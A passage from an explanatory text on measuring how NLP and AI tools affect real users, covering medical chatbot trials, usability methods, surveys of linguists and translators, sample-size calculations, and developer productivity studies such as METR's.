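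This doesn't prove that the workers relied on the models too much. The task was subjective, people often disagreed even without suggestions, and some suggestions may have been better than a hurried worker's first choice. Workers with suggestions also didn't fail more of the questions that checked whether they had understood the task. But a score against assisted labels doesn't measure agreement with independent human judgment. If the organisers of a shared task save money by having annotators correct one model's draft, systems that resemble that model will have an advantage.

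### What users tell the system and what they take from its answer

A benchmark question contains all the information needed to answer it, and a program reads the answer. With a chatbot, the user has to supply the information and then decide what to do with the reply.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to effective human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much of a language model's medical knowledge is lost when people use it. They gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever sources they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

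| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | More often than people using the models | About as often as people using the models |

In this experiment, people did no better with the chatbot than with what they already had, and they were worse at naming the condition. A hospital that knew only the first row might expect the chatbot to be a great help to its patients.

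In the conversations, users often left out symptoms. In more than half of a sample of 30, the user's first message contained only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and many users then named the wrong condition or none. Improving a model's medical knowledge would do little to fix either problem. A model that asked better questions and gave a clearer final recommendation might help more.

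The participants were not specialists, and they were acting out a scenario instead of describing their own pain. A doctor would know which symptoms to report and could rule out some of the suggestions, so the result does not apply directly to clinicians. The models were also from 2024, and later ones may handle such conversations better.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 multi-turn conversations, with another model playing the user. An AI judge found that the models showed the desired behaviour, such as helping a student to reason independently, in 68.7% of evaluations, and avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. These results suggest that conversation remains a weakness, but tests with simulated users cannot show whether a real person would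 now reach the right diagnosis. The paper also cites a test in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse, on average, when they received instructions over several turns instead of all at once. Models face a similar situation when patients mention their symptoms one at a time.

Even experts can struggle to act on an answer. In the clinical search experiment, van der Vegt and colleagues examined why participants still got almost half of the questions wrong. They classed a document as helpful if people had relied on it when changing a wrong answer to a right one, and as misleading if people had relied on it and then answered wrongly. For 272 of the 767 wrong answers (35%), the participant had opened more helpful documents than misleading ones.

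These classes depend on the participants' own answers, so they are only a rough guide to what the documents said. But interpretation of the documents differed more between successes and failures than any other factor in the analysis, and much more than the quality of the search results. Van der Vegt and colleagues suggest that a tool for combining evidence from several papers might improve clinical decisions more than a better ranking formula.

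## Interviews and small studies with specialists

Developers can watch a few intended users at work to discover a missing function or an awkward format long before a system reaches a leaderboard. This works best before anyone has decided what the model should output.

### The steps of user-centred design

*User-centred design* is a way of developing software in which developers involve users from the start and revise the product after each round of feedback. The international standard for it is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which prefers the name human-centred design because the people affected include more than the users. For the library's place-name finder, the procedure would look like this:

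1. Watch librarians index a newspaper with their present tools, and note where they slow down and what happens to the index afterwards.
2. Write down what the new tool has to do, for example distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.
3. Make a rough prototype. A sketch on paper is enough at first.
4. Watch librarians try to do real work with it.
5. Revise the requirements and the prototype, and repeat.

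According to ISO, many needs emerge only during development, partly because users can express them better when they have a possible solution in front of them. Developers therefore can't get a complete list of requirements by asking at the start. Rice and colleagues add that a prototype helps people from different disciplines talk to each other, since it is hard to explain in the abstract what a language model can and can't do. In the glossing case, a sheet of paper with one sentence and a made-up gloss line would probably have led a linguist to ask where the segmentation was.

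*CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with six professional translators, which lasted 42 minutes on average. The translators described their tools, translated a sentence while explaining their choices, and imagined an ideal program. One complained that chatbots rewrite everything at once, so translators can't tell whether a chatbot has corrected a term or only changed the style, and have to check it all again. The researchers therefore built a tool that makes separate suggestions for seven aspects of quality, such as accuracy, terminology and style, and adapts to the translator's edits. In a test with 30 licensed translators, revising drafts took 33.8% less time with this tool than with an ordinary chatbot.

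The researchers would not have arrived at that design from BLEU scores. But they did not build a second tool without the interviews, so it is unknown how much the interviews contributed. *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles* raises a similar doubt about the whole approach. It finds the role of a well-known set of principles (early focus on users, measurement and repeated revision) in published case studies unconvincing.

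### Methods and questionnaires

| Method | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual interview | The researcher watches ordinary work and asks about it | How the expert works now, and why |
| Think-aloud session | The expert says what they are thinking while using the prototype | What confuses the expert, and what they expected instead |
| Correction log | Software records every edit and its time | Which output the expert keeps, changes or deletes |
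| System Usability Scale (SUS) | The expert rates ten statements after using the tool | How easy the tool seems to use |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | The expert rates a finished task on six scales | How demanding the work felt |

The University of Glasgow's *Contextual Inquiry* advises researchers conducting contextual interviews to ask questions as if they were learning the job, then repeat the steps back so that the participant can correct them. *Software Usability Engineering* points out that interviews held after the work capture only the experience as people remember it. For example, a linguist might recall segmenting a word and then glossing it, when a recording would show them going back and forth between the two.

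Thinking aloud slows experts down, so researchers should measure their speed on different sentences. They can measure it from a correction log, but the log doesn't show why the expert made each edit. A sentence left unchanged may be correct, or the expert may not have read it.

The SUS alternates positive and negative statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

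SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for the odd-numbered statements + sum of (5 − rating) for the even-numbered ones]

Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100, and answering 3 to every item gives a score of 50. The NASA-TLX covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Neither questionnaire measures usefulness by itself, because neither covers how the user would otherwise do the work. Researchers can get closer by having people fill in the NASA-TLX twice, once after working with the new tool and once after doing similar work in their usual way.

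### A one-day trial with five linguists

Suppose a research group has a glossing model with a rough interface, and five documentary linguists can each spare two hours on the same day. Two researchers can hold all five sessions if one runs three and the other runs two.

A week earlier, each linguist sends 60 unglossed sentences with translations from a current project and confirms that the speakers' community allows this use. The researchers randomly divide the sentences into two sets, run the model on one, and keep all the output. The linguist brings a computer with their usual software and their own dictionary of earlier analyses, because a comparison with glossing done without these tools would exaggerate how much the model helps.

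| Minutes | Task | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | Gloss a few sentences in the usual way, while the researcher asks questions | Steps, programs, dictionary searches |
| 20–35 | Load sentences into the prototype and correct some while thinking aloud | Confusion, requests for help |
| 35–55 | Work silently with the first method | Time per sentence, every edit, deleted suggestions |
| 55–75 | Work silently with the second method | The same |
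| 75–85 | Fill in the NASA-TLX for each method and the SUS for the prototype | Ratings |
| 85–95 | Reread finished sentences from both methods in mixed order | Mistakes missed the first time |
| 95–105 | Gloss more sentences with either method | Which one the linguist picks |
| 105–120 | Interview | Missing functions, reasons for the choice |

Three linguists start the silent work with the prototype, and two start with their usual method. Afterwards, the researchers sort the edits by whether they address a wrong analysis, an unfamiliar convention, missing information or formatting. A more accurate model would reduce only the edits that address wrong analyses.

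The researchers should agree before the trial on which findings would stop further work on accuracy:

- The output lacks something that the linguist has to add to every sentence.
- Three or more linguists cannot get their texts into or out of the prototype without help.
- Three or more delete most of the suggestions and start again.
- Several linguists miss serious mistakes with the prototype that they don't make otherwise.
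- Confidentiality rules or the wishes of a community rule out the tool for the texts it was meant for.

A slow first session does not show that a tool is unhelpful, because people get faster with practice. In the test by Wang, Wu and colleagues, translators' speed with the new tool improved relative to the chatbot from one sentence to the next. If the trend was steady over the ten sentences, their estimates imply that translators took about a quarter longer with the new tool than with the chatbot on the first sentence, but only about a third as long on the tenth. Twenty minutes may therefore be too short to judge speed. Translators may also have sped up partly by checking less carefully, although the scores for the finished translations rose over the session.

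### What five people can establish

One linguist is enough to reveal a missing function, such as the segmentation that GlossLM lacked. The chance of discovering a less obvious problem depends on how many users it affects. If it affects a share *p* of users, and each of *n* participants is an independent draw from those users, the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a problem that affects 30% of users and a trial with five, this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83.

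| Users affected | 1 participant | 3 participants | 5 participants | 10 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |

Researchers have long disagreed about whether five people are enough. *Usability testing* (2010) describes claims from the 1990s that four or five people reveal 80% to 85% of an interface's problems. It contrasts them with a later study of websites, in which the first five people revealed only 35%. The formula can account for both results. If all problems were equally common, five people would find 85% of them when each affected about 32% of users, and 35% when each affected about 8%. People use a website in many different ways, so each person may run into different problems.

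The results of a small study also depend on who happens to take part. *Developing a FPGA-supported touchscreen writing / drawing system for educational environments* (2017) describes an experiment by Faulkner that drew groups of five from 60 participants. The groups found 85% of the known problems on average, but individual groups found between 55% and 100%. With groups of ten, the lowest figure was 82%.

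The formula fits specialists less well than it fits website users. If five linguists each work on a different language, a model's errors with prefixes may affect one of them in every sentence and never affect the others. The formula also assumes that the researcher notices the problem when it occurs.

If none of the five participants in a study has a problem, that is weak evidence that other users won't. A fault that affects 45% of users would still affect none of the five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

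Five people are far too few to estimate an average saving. Suppose they save 20% of their time on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between them. The 95% confidence interval is

20 ± 2.78 × 25 / √5 = 20 ± 31

so the true average could be anything from a loss of 11% to a saving of 51%. They can't rank two similar systems either. If 55% of all linguists would prefer system A to system B, the chance that most of a group of five will prefer A is only 59%.

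*Fighting Against XSS Attacks* (2018) found 16 usability problems in a library of security code and explained people's mistakes with just ten participants. That was too few to test whether participants' backgrounds affected their results.

### Why linguists seldom use NLP tools

Even a tool with the right output may be too hard to install. *Understanding the Gap* (Gessler, Palmer and von der Wense, 2025) surveyed 30 documentary linguists and 19 NLP researchers, and interviewed 17 of them, to find out why linguists rarely use the systems that researchers have been building for them for over 20 years.

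Nineteen of the linguists had never used an NLP system in their work. Thirteen of these said they were unsure how to set one up and fit it into their work. Six lacked suitable hardware, and six doubted it would be worth the effort. Among the 11 who had used one, six said it had saved more work than it created, one said it had saved as much as it created, and four said they had lost time. In four of the six successful cases, an NLP researcher had helped.

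The NLP researchers' views on how hard their systems were to use varied with their experience. Seven of the 11 whose systems nobody had applied thought that a person without technical training could use them. Of the eight whose systems linguists had used in real work, seven had operated the system themselves, and all seven said that the project could not have used it without them.

The librarian's sum leaves out this initial cost. If setting up a tool takes time *F* and the project has *N* sentences, the tool saves time overall only if

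*N* × (*s* − *c* − *e* × *r*) > *F*

A tool that saves 10 seconds per sentence but takes 20 hours to set up makes up for that time only after 7,200 sentences, and a small documentation project may never have that many. Halving the set-up time would halve that number. A better model might save more time per sentence, but a leaderboard gives developers no reason to make set-up faster.

Linguists mostly work in two programs, ELAN and FLEx. In six of the eight applied projects, somebody had to move data by hand between the NLP system and the linguists' software, which added work every time. Gessler and colleagues conclude that models need to be integrated into those programs to be practical. One linguist wanted something more basic, a better interface for FLEx itself.

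The interviews also covered a case in which a doctoral student trained a speech recogniser on field recordings until its error rate looked decent. The recogniser then failed badly on a new recording, and the student never found out why.

Incentives make these problems harder to solve. NLP researchers publish many small projects that each take months, while a linguist may work on one language for decades. One NLP researcher suggested that linguists organise shared tasks themselves, because computer scientists like a well-defined problem. This could help with the first of the four links, since linguists would decide what the output has to contain. It would do little to make tools easier to install, because teams in a shared task usually submit predictions instead of software that a linguist can run.

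### What translators say about their tools

Translators have easier access to software than linguists do, and their objections are different. Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI*, interviewed 19 professionals working in 11 languages. A legal translator refused to use large language models because the documents are confidential. Two others used them only on short fragments, to keep control of the text. Some could use only the tools their agency had approved. A higher translation score would not change any of these decisions, although the legal translator might accept a model that runs on their own computer.

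Those who did use language models mostly used them to look things up, such as vocabulary or cultural background. One translator of Sanskrit and other old Indian languages found them better than dictionaries for definitions. A benchmark that scores complete translations doesn't measure this use. The legal translator compared using AI for drafting to having a pot on the stove, because "you can't turn your back to it."

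Wang, Reiter and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences on a much larger scale in *Beyond Accuracy*. They collected 79,286 posts and comments about machine translation, written between 2019 and 2025 on four social media platforms, and used a language model to sort them by the writer's role. AI developers and users discussed the same topics but meant different things. To developers, efficiency meant computing cost and speed, while users thought of the time they saved by post-editing. Developers judged quality by model performance, while users considered context, terminology and tone.

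The table shows the percentage of positive posts minus the percentage of negative ones.

| Group | Translation systems such as DeepL | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | +21.1 | +7.8 |
| Language learners | +3.9 | +29.7 |
| Companies selling language services | +15.8 | +14.1 |
| Professional translators | −20.8 | −25.6 |

Translators were the only group with more negative than positive posts. They seemed to dislike language models more than the older systems, but with only 414 and 211 posts, that difference could be due to chance. The sorting was right for 82% of a checked sample overall but only 73% on Facebook, which supplied about three-quarters of the original collection. Some Facebook advertisements also got past the filter, which may be one reason the companies look so satisfied.

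*Public perceptions of machine translation* (Zhao, 2026), a summary for translators by one of the researchers, suggests that translators may be worried about their profession, including pay and job losses. A negative post about a tool therefore doesn't show that the tool is slow or inaccurate. A translator could finish a text faster with it and still earn less if the agency cuts the fee. Developers need to know about both effects, but only the change in speed is evidence of how the software affects the work.

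### Volunteers, politeness and behaviour

People who agree to take part in a study may not resemble those who don't. Chechelnitsky and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, referrals and social media. Gessler and colleagues recruited through professional networks, including the mailing list of a group devoted to NLP for endangered languages, and 29 of their 30 linguists already knew of NLP systems that could help them. Use of such systems is probably rarer among linguists in general than the 11 in 30 in this study. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026) cites a survey in which translators said they used generative AI for productivity, better terminology and inspiration when stuck. All 268 respondents already used it, so the survey can't show why others don't.

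Participants may also be polite, especially if the person asking built the tool. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that gives advice on laptops and rated it 4.36 out of 5 on average, yet the think-aloud sessions revealed seven usability problems. The participants may have liked the chatbot despite its faults, but a team with only the ratings would have missed them. Politeness makes praise less informative than criticism, so a complaint made directly to a developer deserves attention. It helps to have someone outside the team hold the interviews, or to have participants compare two versions without knowing which is new.

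Aalto University's *Experiential Contextual Inquiry* notes that people may behave differently when somebody is watching. A linguist might check every label during an observed trial but only skim them a month later. Novelty can also distort opinions, since a tool that impresses people in a first demonstration may be less useful by the hundredth text. ISO includes long-term monitoring in its procedure, and continuing to log corrections after the trial would show whether people still use the tool and how much they correct.

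What people say they prefer may differ from what they do. The fact-checkers, for example, rated harm as most important but gave verifiability more weight when choosing claims. One of the interviewed translators said they avoided language models for fear that the companies collect their data, but Chechelnitsky and colleagues also list this person among those who use the models for searching. The translator may make an exception for harmless queries, or the list may be wrong. A usage log could have shown which explanation was right.

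People's behaviour doesn't always reflect their preferences either. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites European surveys in which the share of translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30% in 2023 to over 50% in 2025, even though translators' posts online were mostly critical. The businesses may have found it profitable while the translators had little choice. One in-house translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that their employer was pressing them to use AI to work faster. The ten minutes of free choice near the end of the one-day trial avoid that pressure.

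Some interview findings also go out of date faster than others. The Chartered Institute of Linguists, a British professional body, concluded in January 2026 that AI had improved much faster than expected. In its slides, *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), it acknowledges that its long-standing message that AI performs poorly in non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of them. A complaint about accuracy may no longer apply to the next model, but a translator who is bound by confidentiality or answers personally for the text will have the same requirements next year.

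## Timed and randomised studies of assisted work

A one-day trial with five people can reveal what a tool lacks, but it is too small to show how much time the tool saves. To measure this, researchers have to time more people, keep everything but the tool the same, and randomly assign who uses it and when. They have done this with linguists, database curators and programmers, and the results often contradict what the participants believed.

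### Designing a fair comparison

Developers who want to know whether a glossing tool saves linguists time should compare it, as in the one-day trial, with the best method linguists use now, such as Toolbox with a dictionary of earlier analyses.

Researchers should then randomly assign which sentences the linguists gloss with the tool. If linguists choose, they may gloss the hard sentences without it, which would make the tool look faster than it is. Researchers can randomise *items*, so that every linguist glosses some sentences with the tool and others without it, or *people*, so that each linguist either always uses the tool or never does. Randomising items takes fewer participants, because it compares each linguist's speed with and without the tool. Randomising people is suited to measuring effects that last beyond a single item, such as burnout in the UCLA scribe trial.

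A study in which every participant works both ways is a *crossover*. A simple version has two groups and two sets of sentences:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with the tool | Set B with the usual method |
| 2 | Set A with the usual method | Set B with the tool |

Nobody sees the same sentence twice, and half of the linguists use the tool first, so practice and tiredness affect both methods equally. A crossover study can still mislead if the first session changes how people work in the second. For example, after an hour with the tool, a linguist may remember its labels and gloss faster without it. A break between the sessions reduces this effect but may not remove it.

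The analysis also has to allow for differences between people and between sentences. Suppose one linguist takes 100 seconds per sentence with the usual method and 80 with the tool, while a faster colleague takes 50 and 40. The tool saves each of them 20%. But if only the slower linguist uses it, the comparison is 80 seconds against 50, and the tool seems to make the work 60% slower. A suitable model is

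log(time) = average + linguist + sentence + session + β × tool + noise

where *tool* is 1 if the linguist used the tool for that sentence and 0 otherwise. The other terms account for slow linguists, hard sentences and practice. Logarithms turn equal percentages into equal amounts, so both linguists in the example have the same β, and exp(β) − 1 gives the proportional change in time.

The statistical model must also treat timings from the same person as related. If five linguists each gloss 200 sentences, the study has 1,000 timings, but from only five people. An analysis that ignores this will produce a margin of error that is far too narrow.

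Researchers should measure quality along with time, because a translator who overlooks errors finishes sooner. Reviewers who don't know which method produced a text can check a sample from each. It also helps to decide before the trial how much quality users would give up for speed, because otherwise researchers can emphasise whichever result turns out better.

### How many people a trial needs

For a crossover, the approximate number of participants is

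*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the tool makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, or an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The effect δ is the cut in time on the log scale, so a 15% cut gives δ = −log(0.85), or 0.1625. σ is the standard deviation of the measured effect across participants.

If σ is 0.4, the formula gives 48, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 50. A σ of 0.4 is a lot of variation. If the typical saving is 15%, about two-thirds of the participants would have results between a 43% saving and a 27% loss.

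The figure of 50 participants assumes that each person works both with and without the tool, and that 0.4 describes the differences within each person. If the researchers instead split people into two groups, and 0.4 describes how much people in the same group differ in speed, the trial needs about 190 participants.

| Cut in time to detect | Participants in a crossover | Participants in two separate groups |
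|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 | 42 |
| 15% | 50 | 190 |
| 5% | 480 | 1,910 |

The last row is discouraging for anyone who wants to compare the top two systems in a shared task. People's results would probably vary less between two similar systems than between a tool and no tool, so fewer than 480 might be enough, but the number would still be large.

Having each person do more sentences reduces the number of participants needed, but only up to a point. The variance in the example is 0.4², or 0.16. Suppose that 0.05 of this is noise from timing only ten sentences per method, and that 0.11 reflects real differences in how much the tool helps each person. Forty sentences per method would cut the noise to a quarter and reduce the number of participants needed from 50 to just under 40. Adding more sentences could not reduce it much below 35.

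Measurements of ordinary work are even noisier. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their software developers an AI coding assistant. Among 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, even though the experiments included nearly a hundred times as many people as the crossover in the example.

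### Two linguists, twelve conditions

Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two documentary linguists as they labelled morphemes in Uspanteko. One was an expert who had worked extensively on Uspanteko and was a native speaker of a closely related Mayan language. The other was an experienced fieldworker who was new to the language and relied on a dictionary. The texts were already segmented, so the linguists only had to choose labels.

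The experiment varied whether the program suggested labels and whether it chose the next clauses in their original order, at random, or by *uncertainty*, which means picking the clauses whose labels it predicted with the least confidence. This gave six combinations for each of two linguists, or twelve conditions. In every round, each linguist labelled ten clauses under each combination, so learning the language over time could not favour any one combination. The program then retrained on the new labels. After 56 rounds, each linguist had labelled 3,360 clauses.

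Baldridge and Palmer wanted to know how quickly the linguists' labels produced an accurate labelling program. This differs from finishing the texts, though the program could later help with the rest. They measured the labelling effort by both the number of morphemes and the time taken.

The results depended on whether the work was measured in morphemes or in time. By morphemes, the linguists seemed about equally effective when they worked through the texts in order without suggestions, and the newcomer's labels for random clauses, made with suggestions, even seemed to beat the expert's for uncertain clauses, made without them. The expert was clearly ahead in that last comparison when the work was measured in time, averaging 4.1 seconds per morpheme to the newcomer's 8.0. Many studies of this kind would not detect this difference, because they simulate the annotator and assume that every item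 takes the same time.

To compare conditions, Baldridge and Palmer averaged the program's accuracy over the first 12,500 seconds of work and calculated how much of the remaining error a change removed:

error reduction = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (100 − old accuracy)

The table shows the effect of adding suggestions.

| Order of clauses | Expert | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 6.3% | 10.2% |
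| Random | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Most uncertain first | 0.4% | −9.9% |

(The paper gives 12,500 seconds as about 35 hours, but it is about three and a half.)

The expert gained little from suggestions except when working in the original order. This fits the librarian's calculation, since someone who labels a morpheme in four seconds has little time to save. The newcomer gained more, but did worse when the program offered suggestions for the clauses where its confidence was lowest. Those suggestions are the most likely to be wrong, and a newcomer is less able to spot the errors.

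Even so, every form of help beat the usual practice of working through texts in order without suggestions. The largest error reductions were 14.5% for the expert and 19.2% for the newcomer, and most of the improvement came from the choice of clauses. A leaderboard for labelling accuracy wouldn't measure how well a program chooses clauses.

Compared with existing annotations of the same texts, the newcomer's labels were more accurate than the expert's in five of the six combinations. This does not necessarily show that the newcomer's work was better, because the comparison marked the expert down for analyses the expert had changed since those annotations appeared. The expert had also given 8.7% of the morphemes a new label for Spanish loanwords, which always counted as wrong. The expert was more consistent than the newcomer, labelling 88% of morphemes the same way both times when a clause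 came up twice, compared with 82% for the newcomer.

The study had one expert and one newcomer, so it can't separate the effect of expertise from other differences between them. The suggestions also came from a program that reached only about 79% accuracy when trained on all the available data. A more accurate program might have helped the expert more.

### Text mining for biomedical curators

Curators of biomedical databases read research papers and record facts from them, such as which proteins interact. *Assisted Curation* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2008) tested whether curators work faster with a text-mining program that marks proteins and possible interactions. Four experienced curators worked on four papers under three conditions, and no curator worked on the same paper twice. One condition replaced the program's marks with human annotations, to imitate a program that performs as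 well as a person.

| Help | Records entered | Average time per record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 312 seconds |
| Text-mining program | 141 | 243 seconds |
| Human annotations | 170 | 205 seconds |

The program cut the time per record by 22%. Human annotations cut it by 34%, which is the most the program could save with a better score. In separate tests, the program's F1 score was about 74 out of 100 for finding names and 52 for finding interactions. Raising both to the level of a human annotator would have saved the curators only another 38 seconds per record, because they still had to read the paper and fill in the form.

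These averages are uncertain, because the standard deviation without help was 327 seconds, larger than the average. The saving also came partly from entering more records. If the averages cover all records equally, the total time fell only from about 10.5 hours to 9.5 with the program and 9.7 with human annotations. The extra records would still be a benefit if they were good, but a senior curator had not finished checking them.

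On average, the curators disagreed that either kind of help had sped up their work, rating that claim 3.75 in both conditions on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Their impression was reasonable if they spent nearly as long on each paper but found more in it.

In a later experiment, one curator tried two other versions of the program. The high-recall version marked most of the real names along with many false ones, and the high-precision version marked fewer names but was usually right.

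| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 77 | 73 | 75 |
| High recall | 51 | 79 | 62 |
| High precision | 89 | 43 | 58 |

The curator liked the high-recall version best, although its F1 was 12 points lower than the balanced version's. The curator skim-read papers and used the marks to spot facts that were easy to miss. Alex and colleagues suggest that a more meticulous reader might prefer high precision. Nobody timed this comparison, so it shows only a preference. Another test, also with one curator, compared two ways of making the marks consistent. The curator worked 28% faster with one but preferred the other.

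### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known recent trial of this kind, which tested AI coding tools. The researchers, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, worked with 16 developers who had spent an average of five years on the software projects in the study. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

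| Source | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect is 2% to 39% more time, but a survey at the end of the study would have recorded a substantial gain.

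Two features of the design make the result more credible. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller ones. They also had to get the code through their project's normal review, and the measured time included the changes reviewers asked for, which kept the standard of the work roughly constant.

The analysis shows why a model needs to account for differences between items. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. But by chance, those tasks were also slightly harder, since developers had expected them to take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore used the model

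log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

which reduced the estimate to 19%.

The researchers found evidence for several causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they used it expecting too much of it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. In preliminary tests, an AI working alone often got the core of a task right but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count such a solution as a success.

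Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have gained comfort rather than speed, like the doctors who used DAX.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

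METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore missing. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made recruitment harder too. Tasks had also become difficult to time, because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

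*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speed-up of about 20%, compared with about 6% overall in METR's data. This reanalysis deliberately leans towards high values to explore this selection. The true speed-up may be higher still for developers who refused to take part.

Asking people directly avoids the selection of tasks but again relies on their beliefs about their own work, which may be wrong. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. Such estimates can be too low as well as too high, since the curators had noticed no gain when the measurements showed one.

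### More code, but fewer extra releases

METR's trials measured how long a fixed task took. Larger studies count what developers produce, and their results depend on the stage of the process at which they count it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a target of doubling *pull requests* per engineer within a year by using AI. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product.

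| | Before the target | End of the study, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Share reviewed by a program | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company reached its target. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it was due to AI. Nobody randomised who used AI or how heavily, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

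The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. However, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and much of the extra human review consisted of approvals without comment. The target did not include any of this. Reversals are also a crude measure of quality, because they can miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

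In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

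| What the study counts | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the newest tools. *AI boosts worker productivity*, by Eastwood for MIT Sloan, explains that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Commits still rose by 140% when those agents are excluded. The figure for releases also covers only developers who had released something in the weeks before adopting a tool, which excludes most of the sample.

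Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages of work that people still do. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of writing code and 60 hours of reviewing, testing and deciding what to build. Even if AI cut the writing time to zero, the team could release only about 1.7 times as often (100/60). A model that scores higher on writing code does little to shorten the other 60 hours.

More releases may not help users either. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four online stores they examined, but in none did total use during the first three months after launch increase. The new applications may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, so it would miss any gains there.

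### Measuring effects after deployment

Even a good trial usually takes place under special conditions. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter (2026) argues for also measuring what changes once people use a system in their normal work, and describes four ways to do it.

| Design | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 2,553 smokers received a computer-tailored letter, a standard letter or a thank-you note | Tailored letters did not help more people quit |
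| A/B test | 88,106 visitors to an online shop saw reviews translated by a general or a customised system | Purchases per visit rose by 8.7% with the customised system |
| Before-and-after study | 20 clinicians wrote consultation notes, then edited generated ones for seven months | Editing was 9% faster, with slightly fewer mistakes |
| Observational study | Staff classified 3,500 news alerts for credit officers | 23% contained new information |

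An *A/B test* randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions and records what they do. It is the most practical way to detect a small difference between two similar systems, because a busy website can supply tens of thousands of participants. But it measures only what the website can record, such as purchases. More purchases benefit the shop, but they don't show whether a customer who read a translated review bought the right product.

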